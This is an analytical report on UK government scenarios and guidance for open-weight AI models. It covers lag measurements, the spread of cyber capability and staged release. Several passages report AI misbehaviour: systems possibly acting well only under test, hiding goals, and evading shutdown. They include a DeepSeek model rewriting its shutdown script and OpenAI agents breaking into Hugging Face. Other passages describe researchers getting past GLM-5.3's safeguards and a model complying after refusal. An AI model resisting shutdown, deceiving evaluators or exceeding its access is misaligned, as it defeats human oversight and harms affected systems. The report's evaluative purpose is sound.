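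The first policy problem GO-Science drew from this scenario was the difficulty of holding open-source developers to account, especially across borders. In the fuller report, it suggested that governments consider ways to "track, control, or shut [models] down post-release". This is hard to reconcile with the same report's statement that a developer can't control how people deploy a model once its weights are freely available. Tracking is partly possible, as 10a Labs' later count of modified models showed, but shutting down a copy on someone's own computer would require access to that computer.

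In the "Wild West" scenario, AI is less advanced, and openness is only one cause of the problems. Large companies compete with start-ups and open-source developers in many countries, and authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models. Criminals clone voices and faces for fraud, and free language models produce deceptive text that nobody can identify as AI-generated. The mainstream companies have fairly good safeguards, but these make little difference because so many other systems are available. The police struggle more with the amount of crime than with any single new danger. The variety of AI products also creates new digital businesses, whose jobs make up for some of those lost to automation.

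The dangers are different in "Advanced AI on a knife edge", where a large company launches a system that it describes as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The company keeps the weights secret and sells access at a price most people can afford, and open-source developers are far behind. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but the evaluators aren't sure whether it behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Some researchers fear that it could improve itself until nobody can control it. An API gives the company some protection against misuse by customers but very little against deception by the model.

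The other two scenarios are also closed. In "AI disrupts the workforce", a few large companies control access tightly and most users trust the systems, but many people lose their jobs. In "AI disappoints", progress is slow enough for smaller developers to begin catching up, although GO-Science gave the scenario the lowest score for access.

In the table, the two open scenarios have the two lowest safety scores, and all three closed ones score 4 or 5. This pattern is partly a result of how GO-Science built the scenarios. When it asked experts which outcomes fit together, they paired open access with less safe systems, and GO-Science used judgements of this kind to decide which combinations were plausible. The experts did not pair controlled access with safer systems, so the high scores of the closed scenarios need some other justification. The 4 for the knife-edge scenario is particularly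 odd, because that scenario describes a world in which nobody can tell whether the most powerful system is lying.

### The missing good outcomes

GO-Science left new government policies out of the scenarios so that officials could add their own and see what changed. It also left out any largely benign scenario, because most of the experts thought that governments would have to act before anyone could deal with the risks properly.

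GO-Science set out to write about bad outcomes, so its five scenarios cover mainly the harms of open release. None of them shows open models doing mostly good, and no scenario with closed models goes well either. The fuller report describes a positive future, with better public services and faster science, but does not specify whether its models are open or closed.

The rule against new policies also disadvantages open models more than closed ones. A closed model still has someone controlling it if the government does nothing. Open models depend more on outside protection, such as rules for the websites that host them, money for defenders, or tests that a model must pass before release. Most of these are policies, so the scenarios can't include them. The rule also worsens the closed scenarios, because no government can break up a monopoly, but it worsens the open ones more because they are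 mainly about misuse.

This is a reasonable way to design a stress test. It is misleading only if readers treat the scenarios as a comparison of open and closed AI, which the scores make tempting.

### From Annex A to the 2025 report

GO-Science published the fuller report in April 2025, but the text is dated January 2024, and the open models it suggests watching are Falcon and Mistral. The scenarios are the same as in Annex A. The main change is that GO-Science now presented openness as a choice for policymakers. Open models could speed up innovation, let more people look for faults, and make the market less concentrated. GO-Science asked whether these benefits were worth the risk of letting anyone adapt a powerful frontier system.

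The GO-Science assessment did not answer the question, but it listed more of what an answer would have to cover than Annex A did. A law that limits open development might also hold back scientific discoveries. If the most capable models are open, a company may need unusually good data to get ahead of its competitors. Since people can share open models freely across borders, GO-Science thought that managing the harm would need a global solution.

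### Open Frontier and the 2026 scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) produced with the AI Security Institute and DSIT, has five new scenarios. GO-Science made the effect of AI on jobs a separate critical uncertainty, bringing the total to six, and renamed safety "security". It also replaced "open source" with the more accurate "open-weight" in most places.

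GO-Science's new scale for access is better than the old one because it has a place for a rich company that publishes its weights. GO-Science moved shortages of chips and data to the heading on capability. The access scale now covers how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, how affordable AI is, and how close open-weight models come to closed ones.

In the "Open Frontier" scenario, progress slows after 2028 because a conflict disrupts chip supplies. Open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones. Most businesses find they don't need the best model and switch to open ones that are cheaper and need less computing power. The leading AI companies lose much of their value, which sets off a wider fall in the markets. By 2030 American, European and Chinese developers are all competitive, prices are low, and countries such as the UK depend less on the US.

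In one of the assessment's scenarios, businesses can adapt open models at very little cost, and the economy benefits. Outsiders can examine the models more thoroughly, which helps researchers make them behave as intended. But people can easily remove the safeguards, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. AI systems carry out hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, and some of these systems have gathered resources and evaded attempts to shut them down.

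The closest any of GO-Science's work comes to testing the effect of openness is a comparison between Open Frontier and "Slow Burn", another of the 2026 scenarios. AI reaches almost the same level of capability in both, but in Slow Burn the gap between open and closed models narrows less and companies are slower to adopt AI. GO-Science gave Slow Burn 4 for security and Open Frontier 2. Open Frontier has more economic growth, but also more job losses and more international tension. The comparison doesn't isolate openness, because progress slows for different reasons in the two scenarios and Slow Burn has less conflict. Still, it shows that GO-Science expects greater openness to bring a more productive economy and considerably more crime if everything else stays roughly the same.

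In an annex on changes since the previous report, GO-Science named the "Wild West" as the closest predecessor of Open Frontier and said the newer scenario highlighted more of the opportunities from open-weight models. It does, but it also describes greater harms. Criminals in the "Wild West" cloned voices and ran scams, whereas those in Open Frontier can automate long attacks on infrastructure.

Its view of concentration changed more. In 2023 it worried about companies becoming too powerful, and by 2026 it was just as concerned about countries. In a scenario called "Transformation Economy", two American companies supply the leading systems, and most of the profits from AI flow out of the UK. The "Open Frontier" scenario avoids this but creates a different dependency, because Chinese models become the standard choice in most of the world outside the US and Europe. A supplier can cut off access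 to an API but can't switch off weights that a business has already downloaded. The business still relies on the supplier for the next version, though, and may not be able to tell whether the current one has hidden flaws.

Across the new set, open models no longer go neatly with danger:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 |
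| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The annex on changes gives Slow Burn an access score of 2, not 3. In the safest scenario, "Augmented Growth", open models have partly caught up. Countries have agreed on safety standards after some serious incidents, and AI helps defenders stop most large attacks. In the least safe, "Take-Off", the leading developers have stopped publishing weights to protect them and limit misuse. Their most advanced system has secretly developed goals of its own and controls critical infrastructure. GO-Science described Take-Off as the successor to the knife-edge scenario and said it had cut the safety score from 4 to 1 partly to reflect the story more accurately.

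In the Transformation Economy scenario, open models give substantial help to criminals and hostile states even though they trail the frontier by about 18 months.

"Unpredictable advanced AI" was the only scenario in which the most capable AI was also open, and GO-Science merged it into Take-Off because the two overlapped. Both involved systems that escape human control, but Take-Off is a closed scenario, so the merger removed the possibility that anyone could download the most powerful agents. GO-Science had some reason to drop the original story, since agents had already arrived by 2026 and the examples it cited came from OpenAI and Anthropic, not from a group of open-source developers. But the danger in the story doesn't depend on who builds the first agent if open versions follow soon afterwards.

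GO-Science cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open versions follow after about three months, and observed that the gap had shortened even though progress had been rapid. This undermines the assumption, behind both sets of scenarios, that open models will catch up mainly when progress is slow. A scenario with fast progress and strong open models is at least as plausible as some of those GO-Science kept, and it would be the hardest for a government to manage.

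Leaving it out has already had a practical effect. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It did not choose Open Frontier, which has a low score for capability.

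## The forecast that open models would stay behind

Both October 2023 annexes predicted that open models would improve but stay behind the best closed ones. Annex B judged open models "highly unlikely to be more capable than leading commercial frontier models by 2025". Annex A reported that most of the experts the UK government had consulted did not think open models would catch up with the leading companies.

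The prediction has held up. The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, by two to eight months on most broad measures. But the annexes did not estimate how far behind open models would be, and a few months is not long to prepare before anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability.

### Money, computing power and Meta

Over the roughly 18 months that Annex B covers, the government expected the worst harm from generative AI to be digital, such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images. It thought AI would "almost certainly" let less sophisticated attackers attempt things they couldn't do before. It worried about open models, especially those without effective safeguards, because they put the technology in more hands.

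The government gave each of its probability phrases a range. "Almost certain" means 95–100%, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%, and "remote chance" means 0–5%. The government used "highly unlikely" rather than "remote chance" for the possibility that an open model would take the lead, so it allowed up to a one in five chance of that happening.

The reasoning in both annexes was about resources. Annex B counted 21 notable AI systems built in 2022. Companies working alone built 20 of them, and universities working alone built none. In Annex A, the government added that academics and open-source communities generally could not pay for their own computing power, nor could most start-ups, and that the cost of training a leading model would probably keep rising.

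The government qualified this argument in two ways. A method that gave similar performance with much less computing power could change this forecast, and anyone could develop one, including open-source developers. Meta was an exception because it had the resources to compete at the frontier and kept publishing larger and better models.

### Overtaking, drawing level and arriving later

It is easy to confuse three claims about open models:

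- They will overtake the best closed models.
- They will draw level with them.
- They will reach a dangerous level of ability later than closed models do.

Annex B's 10–20% probability applies only to open models overtaking closed ones. The experts in Annex A discussed open models catching up, and the government gave no date or probability for this. Neither annex includes a forecast of how long after closed models open ones would become dangerous. That delay matters most for safety, because a model that can break into a hospital's network is just as useful to a criminal when a better model exists.

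If a closed model first crosses some danger threshold in month *t*, and open models are *g* months behind, an open model will cross it at about *t* + *g*. For example, if *t* is January 2027 and *g* is 6, an open model will cross the threshold in July 2027. Until then, the companies that run closed models can still block dangerous requests, and defenders can use the time to repair their systems. If the repairs take nine months, anyone will be able to download the model for three months before the defences are ready. A forecast that open models will stay behind implies only that *g* is greater than zero, so it would be correct whether *g* were two weeks or five years.

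Researchers can measure only gaps that open models have already closed, so *g* is a guess based on past gaps. Defenders also can't start preparing in month *t* unless they know that a model has crossed the threshold. If a company builds a dangerous model in January and doesn't disclose it until April, most defenders will have lost half of a six-month gap.

### How researchers measure the gap

Researchers usually combine a model's results on many tests into a single score, then look up when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. They have to make choices at both stages.

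CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, scored the models with a method borrowed from exam marking. The method estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from all the results. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measures the lag by counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. When Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days, although neither the model nor its score had changed.

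Epoch AI instead averages the gap over every day in a period, using its own combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method is also more lenient toward open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule, the gap averaged four months between January and late May 2026. It would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open model's best estimate to be higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its plausible range runs from about 148 to 159, so the rule can count it as level with models that have somewhat higher scores.

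The choice of tests can matter even more. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. CAISI, which had committed to a set of tests in advance and included some that are not public, put the model eight months behind. On a set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

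One plausible explanation is that developers of open models train them more specifically to do well on public tests. Epoch AI suspects this too, and warns that its figures may therefore understate the gap. It also notes that the leading closed companies don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't test them.

A gap in months also doesn't show how much better the closed models are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It also estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found performance in some areas doubling every eight months. At that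 pace, the same lag would mean a ratio of only about 1.5, but if the doubling time fell to three months, the ratio would be almost 2.8. Open models can therefore fall further behind in ability while the gap in months stays the same.

### The gap from 2023 to 2026

When the government published the annexes, open models were far behind. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared Meta's Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests, with the best result of the period set to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was no longer OpenAI's best model, averaged 75.7, and Llama 2 averaged 39.9. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 on the equivalent scale for its period, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months earlier.

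Some of the apparent progress comes from changes in method. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put open models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. A year later Epoch AI found an average gap of three months, but that average went back to January 2023 and so covered much of the same period. The earlier figures were for separate tasks and the later one came from the combined index, so together they are not evidence that the gap fell from 22 months to 3.

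These are the main measurements of general ability:

| Date | Open models | Gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 – October 2025 | Best available, on average | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, at release | 71 days | Raschka |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, at release | 130 days | Raschka |
| January – May 2026 | Best available, on average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
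| July 2026 | Kimi K3, at release | 95 days | Raschka |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days | Raschka |

Annex B's forecast came true whether "by 2025" means the start or the end of that year. At the start, DeepSeek-R1 was more than four months behind. At the end, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released ten days later, scored 153.7. This doesn't show that 10–20% was the right probability, because a forecast of 1% would also have fit the outcome.

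Open models have not caught up with closed models overall, though they sometimes have on particular tests. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released about two months earlier, on all three sets of mathematics problems.

It is much harder to say whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months to four, and the Council on Foreign Relations thought in spring 2026 that the American lead over China might be growing. Mozilla's estimates suggest the gap is closing, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models, faster than for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But that projection is weakly supported because it relies on two fitted curves, and a single strong closed release would make it wrong.

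### DeepSeek and the Chinese developers

In Annex A, the government named no Chinese company as a likely developer of frontier AI, and its two examples of possible newcomers were Amazon and Apple. In one of the scenarios, authoritarian states released advanced models, but the government did not predict in either annex that private Chinese companies would build most of the best open models.

DeepSeek changed expectations with V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. R1 is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem in writing before it answers. It alarmed Americans who had thought China was further behind and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, briefly sent US stock markets down. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. V3 still scored 133 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.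 The government had said that efficiency gains of this kind could change the outlook.

Other Chinese companies followed. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as the largest Llama 2. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington at how quickly America's lead seemed to be disappearing.

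Meta, which the government had named as the exception, did not remain one. Özcan and colleagues describe Llama 4 as falling short of expectations, and Epoch AI lists Meta's 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API. By December 2026 the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts about six months behind the closed frontier and three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The experts were right that universities and volunteers could not afford to compete. But anyone who owns a model can publish its weights, including a wealthy company, and the strongest open models have come from companies. The government treated Meta as an exception, although Meta's example contradicted the forecast. As long as one well-funded developer has a reason to publish, other developers' lack of money doesn't keep open models far behind.

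Computing power may still help explain why open models have not taken the lead, since the closed companies can also use more efficient methods and generally have more hardware. Another possible reason is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, as the Stanford team did with Alpaca. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If the accusation is true, distillation would explain how a developer can stay close to the frontier without passing it, because the method requires a better model to learn from. It could also explain why open models do worse at some skills than others.

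### How much time defenders get

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI calls this gap a "preparation time" for the people who defend computer systems. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to break into completely and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. AISI warns that these results can't be carried over to other abilities, so they can't be used to estimate the gap in biology.

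A model's general score isn't a reliable guide to its hacking skills. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. But in the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on about 20 of them.

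Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. If that rate is typical and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A real company would have alarms and staff watching, which the simulation lacks. But an attacker who runs their own copy of the model can keep trying, paying only for the computing.

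The clearest case of an ability passing from closed models to open ones began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, about five months later, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a slightly longer gap on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills.

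Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so the comparison suits their employer. But AISI found similar weaknesses in earlier open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks but complied when the testers asked again, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Annex B's concern about open models without effective safeguards was well founded.

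Five months was enough to find thousands of flaws, but users aren't protected until they install the repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of the group's findings, includes an experiment from October 2026 on Firefox repairs that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the repairs to build attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A slow update can therefore use up much of the time that the gap provides.

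Less sophisticated attackers, Annex B's main concern, may have to wait longer for an open model they can run at home. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes, so most people would have to rent computers to run it. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If models' hacking skills follow the same pattern, a closed model that crosses a danger threshold in January 2027 would have an open equivalent on rented machines around July 2027, and one on an ordinary gaming computer by January 2028.

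## The guidance on emerging safety processes

The UK government's guidance for developers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, covers nine processes, from testing models to controlling their training data, and recommends three to eight practices for each. The government gathered the practices from companies, academics and civil society groups, and warned that some "may ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable".

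The open release of models comes up in seven places, all within three of the nine processes:

- Responsible capability scaling has four. The choice between an API and open-sourcing is one of the questions that need care. Open-sourcing is the example of an irreversible deployment. A model whose safeguards somebody removes after open-sourcing is an example of unintended use. The fourth is a short paragraph of direct advice.
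- Model evaluations and red teaming (red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has two. One is about the wider community testing open models, and the other is about users removing their safeguards.
- Preventing and monitoring model misuse has one, which explains that the process is meant for models behind an API.

Two more processes mention open-sourcing, but only of tools such as classifiers. The security process has eight practices, several of which are meant to prevent theft of model weights and other assets. None covers a developer who plans to release the weights openly.

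### Irreversible deployment

Most of the advice on open release falls under responsible capability scaling. In this process, a developer first decides what level of risk it won't accept, such as a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. It then works out which test results would show that a model had reached that level, and commits in advance to specific safety measures for that case. When a model produces those results, the developer puts the measures in place, reassesses the remaining risk and goes ahead only if that risk is acceptable. If the measures aren't ready, the developer pauses training or reduces access.

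The right measures depend on the stage the model has reached. The government listed five: further training, small-scale use (for example inside the company), large-scale use (for example through a public API), giving the model tools or internet access, and irreversible deployment, "for example, open-sourcing of models". It thought some models might be dangerous even to possess, because someone could steal the weights, while others would pose a significant risk only if the developer deployed them widely or irreversibly.

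The guidance advised developers to deploy models in small-scale or reversible ways before large-scale or irreversible ones, so that they can notice harm while they can still respond. This is its most useful advice on open release. Developers could still publish weights under this advice, but should do so last.

The number of people with access to a model does not determine whether its release can be reversed. ChatGPT had an enormous number of users in 2023, but OpenAI could have switched it off in an afternoon. If a developer gives a model's weights to only ten researchers and one of them leaks the file, the release is permanent.

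The direct advice on open-sourcing appears, oddly, under the practice of preparing to pause, which otherwise covers stopping training runs, reducing access to deployed models and warning customers that this could happen. The government asked developers to consider the risks of open-sourcing and to acknowledge that some models may pose additional risks "even after mitigation attempts", because of the two problems it had raised in the discussion paper, permanence and fine-tuning. It added that the benefits to researchers, including those working on AI safety, "may in some cases outweigh these potential risks".

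The government didn't explain why it put this advice there, but the placement makes sense. A developer no longer controls an open model after releasing it, so the last chance to pause is just before release.

The phrase "even after mitigation attempts" implies that some models may remain too dangerous to publish whatever the developer does. This is a significant concession, because responsible capability scaling mostly assumes that a developer can go ahead once it has the right safety measures. For such models, the only measure left would be not to publish them, but the government did not draw that conclusion.

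### "Low-risk" and "higher-risk" models

In the section on misuse, the government wrote that open access to "low-risk models" may improve the understanding of AI safety, because more people can examine and test them. It also wrote that developers who open-source their models can't use many of the methods for preventing the misuse of "higher-risk models". Together these statements suggest that developers should publish low-risk models and keep higher-risk ones behind an API. But the government didn't define either term or name a model as an example of either, and it didn't mention Llama 2, the obvious test case.

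The government asked developers to include specific, testable observations in their thresholds, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. The label "low-risk" falls short of this, because two people could agree on every test result for Llama 2 and still disagree about whether it was low-risk.

Leaving the line out was understandable. The government thought the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably. An official line would also have looked a lot like the policy the government said it wasn't making.

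Three years later, there is still no agreed threshold for open models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with the model developer Z.ai. They recommend setting danger thresholds at a lower level of ability for open models than for closed ones, and sorting models into three zones. Developers can publish green models in full, should release yellow ones in stages or only to approved users, and should hold back red ones.

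The zones are still a matter of judgement, and Z.ai has a commercial interest in where their boundaries are set. But Concordia AI and Z.ai clarified a point the government had left vague by counting a model as green only if the risk stays acceptable after somebody has removed its safeguards or fine-tuned it to do harm. A chatbot that is harmless only because it refuses dangerous requests therefore doesn't count as low-risk.

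### What still works once the weights are public

The government wrote its process on misuse for models behind an API, and it was open about the limits of that process. The main practices are filters that block harmful requests and answers, identity checks on customers, restrictions on suspicious accounts, and plans to roll a model back to an earlier version or withdraw it. All of these require the developer to run the model. The government thought developers of open models could still deal with misuse "to some extent", for example by trying to enforce their licences. This is a weak substitute because, as the government had acknowledged in its discussion paper, people often disregard licences.

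Somebody who downloads an open model gets it without the provider's guardrails. A test from November 2026 suggests how much protection this can remove. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters switched on, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

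The other eight processes fare better, though few come through intact:

| Process | Does it still work? | What changes after open release |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Before release only | The developer can apply thresholds to its next model but can't reduce access to this one |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Yes | Anyone can test the model, but the developer can't act on bad results by withdrawing it |
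| Model reporting and information sharing | Mostly | The developer can describe the model and its tests but knows little about how people use it |
| Security controls, including securing weights | Before release only | There is no secret left to protect, except in unreleased models and training data |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Partly | Outsiders can report faults, but a repair reaches only those who install it |
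| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Partly | Users can remove or switch off a watermark |
| Research on the risks of AI | Yes | Outsiders can do work that an API doesn't allow |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Mostly lost | Filters, identity checks, bans and rollback stop working, and users can train away refusals |
| Data input controls and audits | Yes | The model still lacks what the developer left out, until somebody teaches it |

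The processes that work best for open models are those a developer can finish before release, so a developer who plans to publish weights has to do more of its safety work early. For example, under the research process, the government advised companies to have defensive tools ready by the time a model comes out, and to consider delaying the model if they aren't. It gave the same advice for API and open models, although a company that releases too early can suspend an API until the tools are ready and can't do this with an open model.

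### Testing a model without its safeguards

The government recommended letting outside evaluators fine-tune the models they test and use versions without safeguards, two kinds of access that matter most for open models.

If a chatbot refuses to answer any of an evaluator's 100 questions about making a nerve agent, it may still be able to answer all of them, or none. The refusals are useful evidence if the chatbot runs behind an API, because most users will meet them too, but very weak evidence if the developer is about to publish the weights, because people can train the model to stop refusing. A version without refusal training lets the evaluator find out which questions the model is able to answer.

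Fine-tuning also lets evaluators test what a model could learn. The government wrote that evaluators can't fully assess the risks of distributing a model widely unless they can fine-tune it.

The government also worried that evaluators might leak the models. It suggested that a developer that can't be sure an evaluator's computers are secure should give access only through an interface that prevents copying. Evaluators would then fine-tune the model on the developer's own hardware. This is a sensible precaution even if the developer intends to publish the weights, because it may decide not to after seeing the test results.

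This part of the guidance has aged well. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published in August 2025, audits with full access to the model are one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models. (The other is controlling the training data.)

The American developer Thinking Machines did something similar before it released a model called Inkling in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. These versions were no better at dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking than open models already available, so the company published the weights. The government had recommended letting independent evaluators do this fine-tuning, but Thinking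 Machines did it itself. It also described the results only in general terms.

Even tests like these give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone with more time or better data may get it to do more.

### A worked example of the order of release

The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning behind the advice to try reversible deployment first.

- There is a 4% chance that a model has a dangerous ability that the tests before release missed.
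- If it has, people misuse it and cause £100 million of harm a month for as long as they can get hold of it, up to 24 months. By then, defences have caught up.
- While the model is behind an API, the developer has a 25% chance each month of discovering the misuse. If it does, it withdraws the model at the end of that month.
- Once the weights are public, discovering the misuse doesn't stop it.

With an API, discovery takes four months on average (1/0.25), so the expected harm is 0.04 × 4 × £100 million = £16 million. With immediate open release, the misuse lasts the full 24 months, and the expected harm is 0.04 × 24 × £100 million = £96 million.

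Now suppose the developer offers the model through an API for six months and publishes the weights only if nothing has gone wrong. The chance that six months of use fail to reveal the ability is 0.75⁶, or about 18%. Misuse during the trial lasts 3.3 months on average. The 18% chance of another 18 months of misuse adds 3.2 months, for an average total of 6.5 months.

| Plan | Average months of misuse if the ability exists | Expected harm |
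|---|---|---|
| API only | 4.0 | £16 million |
| Six-month API trial, then open release | 6.5 | £26 million |
| Immediate open release | 24.0 | £96 million |

The trial prevents £70 million of expected harm without any change to the model. It also reduces the chance that the developer publishes a model with the dangerous ability from 4% to 0.7%. A government may care more about this reduction than about the expected harm, because 24 months of misuse would cost £2.4 billion.

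Waiting also has a cost. Let *B* be the extra benefit of open release over an API, in millions of pounds a month, from research, cheaper products and so on. Running the trial means losing six months of this benefit, plus the rest of it in the 3.3% of cases where the trial reveals the ability and the developer never publishes the weights. The average cost is therefore 6.6 months of *B*, and the trial is worth it if 6.6*B* is less than 70, or *B* is below about £10.6 million a month.

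Keeping the model behind an API permanently is the safest plan, but it isn't always the best one. Publishing after a trial adds £10 million of expected harm compared with never publishing, and brings 17.4 months of *B* on average. On these figures, the developer should therefore:

- keep the model behind an API if *B* is below about £0.6 million a month
- publish it after a trial if *B* is between £0.6 million and £10.6 million
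- publish it immediately if *B* is higher than that.

The order of release matters much less if the trial is unlikely to reveal anything. If the chance of discovery were 2% a month instead of 25%, six months of API access would reveal the ability only 11% of the time and prevent £9 million of harm. Immediate release would then be better once *B* exceeded about £1.5 million. The chance of discovery could easily be this low, because the API's filters may block the requests that would reveal the ability, or criminals may wait for the weights.

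The order also matters less if people can already download a similar model. If publishing this one would add £5 million of harm a month instead of £100 million, all the harms shrink by a factor of 20, and skipping the trial makes sense once *B* exceeds about £0.5 million. So the government was right that the benefits of openness can outweigh the risks "in some cases", namely when the added harm is small, a trial would teach the developer little, or many people need the weights soon.

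### Staged release in practice

Z.ai tried a short version of this with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it announced that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then opened wider access through an API, and published the weights last.

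GLM-5.3 is another example of a model that gained more ability than its developer planned. Z.ai deliberately trained it to find security flaws. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the company didn't intend the model's score on a test of exploiting flaws to more than double, from 24.4% to 54.4%.

At the 25% monthly rate in the example, a two-week trial would reveal a hidden ability only about 13% of the time. Z.ai's partners probably did better because they were deliberately looking for problems, and they also got a head start on defending their own systems. But later tests by Fasano and colleagues showed that the trial didn't produce strong safeguards.

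A company under attack can't wait for someone else's trial period to end before it gets a model. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help investigate. The guardrails on the leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model whose weights were already public.

Thinking Machines has proposed a longer sequence. A developer would first give a limited group API access, then open the API to the public while monitoring its use, and eventually publish the weights. Before publishing them, it could let users fine-tune the model on the developer's computers without giving them a copy. Ordinary API trials show only how people use the model as the developer built it, whereas hosted fine-tuning would let the developer see how people modify the model while it can still cut off their access.

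Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, so the proposal suits its business. The proposal also doesn't specify how much evidence a developer needs before moving from one stage to the next, which is the hardest question. DeepSeek at least treats the release of weights as a separate decision. Under the policy it published in December 2026, a model that passes the review for its online service needs a second approval before DeepSeek publishes the weights, ChinaTechNews reports.

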